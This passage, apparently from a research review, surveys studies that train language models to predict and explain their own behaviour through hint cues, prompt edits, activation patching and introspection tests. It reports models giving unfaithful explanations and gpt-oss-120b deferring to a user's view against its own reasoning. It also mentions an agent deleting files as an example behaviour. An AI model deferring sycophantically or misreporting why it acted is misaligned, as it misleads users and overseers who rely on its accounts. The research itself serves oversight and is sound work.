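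In one experiment, Guo and colleagues tested how wrong the labels could be by regenerating them at every training step so that a fixed share matched the model's current behaviour. The explanations followed that behaviour when the share was at least 70 percent, and became poor at 60 percent or below. Labels from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also worked, although they agreed with the original Qwen's labels on only 53 percent of examples. With Llama's labels, the accuracy of Qwen's explanations of its own behaviour fell from 88 to 69 percent, but the explanations still matched Qwen's current behaviour better than they matched Llama's. Llama's disagreements may have been less disruptive than the random wrong answers in the first experiment. Each model in the study learned about only one kind of cue, so the results may not carry over to explanations in general.

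### Edits to real conversations

Planted hints are an easy case because the researcher already knows which part of the prompt might matter. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models on the results of CHIVE, their automatic procedure for editing prompts and measuring the effect. For example, after Gemma's mistake about the range of randomNum(max, min), the training question would be whether the description of the range would change if the parameters were named a and b, and the correct answer is yes.

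They trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 questions about its own behaviour, half with the answer yes. These questions came from experiments that Claude Opus had run, so Qwen might have benefited from the choices of a much stronger model. To check this, they also had a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, run experiments on itself, and trained it on about 40,000 questions from those experiments.

The tests used new behaviours from the same collection of conversations and others from PETRI, a tool that tests models in invented safety-related scenarios. Both trained models improved substantially. On every test set, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training.

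The training also improved predictions about the effects of hints, although it did not target them. In one test, a user gave an opinion and then asked whether the author of a story had behaved badly. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that its verdict would change without the opinion. Afterwards it predicted a change in 82 percent of the cases where the verdict did change and 9 percent of those where it did not. On MMLU questions it still predicted a change too often, including in 53 percent of the cases where removing the hint made no difference. Qwen3.5-397B predicted changes too rarely. In the story test it never predicted a change that did not occur, but it predicted only 11 percent of those that did, even though its probabilities ranked the cases much better than these figures suggest.

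The models generalised more widely than earlier training studies had reported. Opus did about as well from the transcript alone, so this doesn't show that the models learned to inspect their own computation. They may have learned which kinds of edit usually change which kinds of behaviour. On the unfiltered questions, which include many about vague causes, the models did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033 AUROC. Most of this advantage came from the vaguest cases, where familiarity with a model's habits probably helps most.

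### Edits to activations

Predicting the result of an activation patch requires some knowledge of the network's internals. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on short factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and inserted activations from a similar prompt about Rome. The explainer received the original prompt, the inserted vector and its location, and had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. The same patch may turn "France" into "Italy" at one location and do nothing at another.

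A trained copy of Qwen predicted the exact result 64 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for Qwen without this training. But the task was narrow. All the sentences stated simple facts, and each patch covered about a quarter of the network's layers, so a model could do fairly well by learning roughly where Qwen stores information about the subject of a sentence.

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe SAE directions. This task involves no intervention, because the labels only describe which texts activate a direction. An explainer could learn the task perfectly without learning what effects the direction has.

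Guo and colleagues used patches to test whether their trained model's explanations depend on the same internal steps as its behaviour. They took two questions with the same hint, where the hint changed the answer to only one, and copied activations from one to the other. At each location, they measured how far the patch moved the model's answer and how far it moved the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across locations. In the model trained without the penalty, whose explanations did not follow its current behaviour, the correlation was 0.527.

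Some correlation is expected because the request for an explanation contains the original question, so a patch that changes how the model processes the hint could affect both outputs even if the model computes them separately afterwards. But both models received the same requests, so the higher correlation is good evidence that the penalty made explanation and behaviour share more computation, although it does not show that the explanations describe that computation.

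*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) proposes making such experiments part of the network's own learning. The system removes, suppresses or replaces its own components, observes how its performance changes, and fits a model that predicts the effects of interventions it has not tried. Tomaszewski tested this on an artificial network whose organisation he designed but hid from the learner. When the number of experiments on pairs of components rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

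In a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that each intervention was paired with another intervention's result. This raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the predictions depended on what each intervention had actually done. Using the predictions to choose changes to the network gave better results than choosing at random, but not significantly better than a simpler system that used its past results directly. On a more realistic image classifier, the approach made the network no more robust than a direct search for repairs with the same resources.

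### Putting the cause into words

A yes-or-no prediction covers only one edit, while a written explanation should help a reader predict the effects of many, including edits the reader thinks of later. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to provide such explanations in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering.

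A model answered a question with a planted cue, such as the user's own opinion, and the same question without it. Another language model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the first run and predicted the answer in the second. If the simulator was wrong, the original model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator could predict the answer. Training then made the rewritten reasoning more likely and the misleading original less likely.

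In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and said she thought it wasn't. After training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned that eating it was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The training rewarded the model for admitting that it was deferring to the user, and did not try to stop it from deferring.

With planted cues, the simulator's score rose by 35 points. With generic changes, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most, it rose by 2. These numbers are not on the same scale. For generic changes, Hase and Potts counted correct predictions. For cues, they used

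√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A simulator that never predicts that a cue influenced an answer scores 0 on this measure, even if most answers are uninfluenced. But the difference in scale can't explain everything. The generic training brought no improvement on general MMLU questions, and on two of the four main data sets the gain came from more predictable answers, not from better reasoning. Hase and Potts inferred this because a simulator given only the answers also improved.

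Neither kind of training improved results on the other kind of test. Training also raised scores only slightly, from 53 to 57, for cues against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect. Scores for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34 to 72. So the models had probably learned a useful habit of reporting that a hint had moved them towards an answer, rather than a general ability to report what influenced their answers.

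Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain the behaviours that CHIVE had found. The target text listed each likely cause with the experiment that supported it and each rejected cause with the experiment that counted against it. This training raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus's 0.64. Qwen3-8B didn't improve. In the story test, its explanations attributed the behaviour to the user's opinion in 84 percent of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82 percent of cases where it hadn't.

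They then gave the explanations to five other language models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weakest of the five but made the strongest less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The trained models had learned to propose specific experiments and confidently predict their results, but these predictions were often wrong. The strongest of the five models could work out what each prediction implied, so the wrong ones misled them.

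Training may have taught the models more than this test could detect. When Karvonen and colleagues looked only at behaviours with one clear trigger, the models named the trigger more often after training than before. This is weak evidence, because the same automatic procedure produced both the explanations used in training and the answers counted as correct.

### Two mechanisms that pass the same tests

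A model that correctly predicts the effect of every tested edit may still misidentify the cause of the behaviour. Suppose a question comes with two hints, a professor's remark in favour of D and a tick beside option D. One model answering the question might choose B without hints but D if given either one. Another might have learned the subject well enough to choose D regardless of the hints.

| Prompt | Either hint is enough | Hints make no difference |
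|---|---|---|
| Both hints | D | D |
| Remark removed | D | D |
| Tick removed | D | D |
| Both removed | B | D |

Someone who tests only one removal at a time will conclude that the hints don't matter, which correctly predicts the result of both edits but wrongly explains the first model. Karvonen and colleagues' main test excludes edits that change several things at once. This makes each result easier to interpret but leaves out the edit that would distinguish these models. Tomaszewski's experiments on pairs of components are meant to find this kind of redundancy, and did, but they did not reliably find synergy, where components contribute more together than they do separately.

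The identifiability theorems of 2022 to 2025 avoid such gaps by requiring interventions that cover every latent variable. But a CHIVE investigation of a training example has only about five to eight experiments, which the investigator picks because they look promising.

A larger set of prompt edits would help, but even a complete set might not reveal the mechanism, just as no set of inputs reveals which two numbers the three-number network adds first. Patching can reveal that order, so a model that predicts the effects of patches may contain information about the mechanism that a perfect predictor of prompt edits lacks.

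Stating the mechanism requires still more: the explainer has to name the quantities that the network computes and say how it combines them, and researchers have to test that statement with new interventions derived from it. Even then, almost any proposed algorithm can pass if researchers are free enough in choosing what to patch. None of the training in these studies rewards a model for stating the mechanism correctly. Li and colleagues' explainers learned what a patch does to the output, and the other language models learned about edits to prompts.

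A model's reports about its own state have the same ambiguity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. The rule could detect interventions reliably without monitoring its own state in any richer sense.

How much researchers need to know depends on their purpose. To decide whether clearer instructions would stop an agent from deleting files, they only need a reliable prediction of the effect of changing the prompt. To remove the tendency from the network, they need to know which internal changes would do so. To be confident that it won't return under untested conditions, they need to understand something closer to the mechanism that produces it.

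### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model that can draw on its own internal states to predict its behaviour should have an advantage over an outside observer with the same evidence. Researchers call this privileged access. Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced the usual test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned one model on examples of its own behaviour and a different model on the same examples, then compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks. A typical task was to predict the second character of the answer the first model would give to a prompt.

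Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was more capable. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did. More examples did not close the gap. The later studies found this advantage on some tasks but not on others.

| Prediction | Trained on its own behaviour | Different model with the same examples |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues: a property of Llama 70B's short answer | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
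| Binder and colleagues: whether a user can sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues: Qwen3-8B's answer without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Li and colleagues: Qwen3-8B's output after a patch | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Li and colleagues: meaning of Llama-3.1-8B's SAE directions (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B), 77.0 (Llama-3-8B) |

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 24,000 questions about each model, and found that neither model answered questions about itself better than the other model did. This conflicts with the result of Li and colleagues, who also used Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage on questions about itself may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when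 the behaviours are more varied.

Another possible reason is that Llama has to guess what Qwen knows, whereas Qwen can predict how it would answer without a hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation, and suggest that it explains their own results. It would work best for answers of a word or a letter. In their tests, models could not beat simple guessing on properties of longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review. Karvonen and colleagues ask how often a behaviour would occur across many replies, mostly long ones, which would be much harder to simulate internally. Self-simulation doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4o was as good as Llama at predicting when a user could sway Llama, although that may depend on habits that another model can learn easily.

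The results for SAE directions suggest that an explainer's similarity to the target model matters more than whether it is the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, described Llama-3.1-8B's directions as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. In this task the explainer receives the target's vector as part of its input, which should be easier to read for a model with similar activations. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but 74.1 after Li and colleagues fitted a map to align the two models' activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study with the same pattern in predicting outputs. Models predicted similar models better, and they predicted themselves no better than that similarity effect would imply.

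One test found evidence of privileged access in models without special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanation of its own answer with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour on other inputs, even when the outside model was stronger. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models' stated judgements about grammar tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports a similar null result for sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

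Singh and colleagues show why such tests need a control given only the input. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations, which looked like introspection. Simple classifiers given only the input words, before the model processed them, predicted the labels as well or better. When Singh and colleagues replaced one set of labels with labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

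In experiments by Guo and colleagues, models explained their new behaviour better than the old behaviour described in their training labels, so the labels alone cannot account for the explanations. Binder and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-4o. After further training changed its behaviour, it predicted the new behaviour with 35.4 percent accuracy and the old with 21.7 percent. In both cases, the model had some information about its current behaviour that was not in the training labels. The model could get this information by running part of the same computation again, which would be useful for oversight even if it isn't introspection in a stronger sense.

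The dispute affects which model a developer should use to predict a target model's behaviour. If other models can learn to predict it as well as the target can, the developer can train one of them instead, without relying on the target's honesty.

### No matched comparison with reconstruction

None of these studies trains one explainer by reconstruction and another on interventions while keeping the target model, data and budget the same. Karvonen and colleagues come closest, testing both approaches with the same questions about Qwen3-8B. Opus did no better with an NLA or an SAE than with the transcript alone. Qwen3-8B did about as well as Opus after training on the results of edits.

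This favours intervention training, but the two arrangements differed in almost every other respect. In one, the trained Qwen made the predictions. In the other, Opus made them after reading text supplied by the NLA and the SAE. Qwen had seen thousands of examples of the test task, from experiments that cost about $26,000 in calls to Opus, while the NLA and the SAE were built without any such examples. Training also changed Qwen's weights, whereas Opus's weights stayed the same.

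In the gene study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, pretraining on perturbations helped more than pretraining on ordinary cells. That comparison was better controlled in one way, because it used the same linear model in both cases. But the amount of data and the pretraining method differed there too, and predicting how a cell responds to a changed gene may have little in common with explaining a language model.
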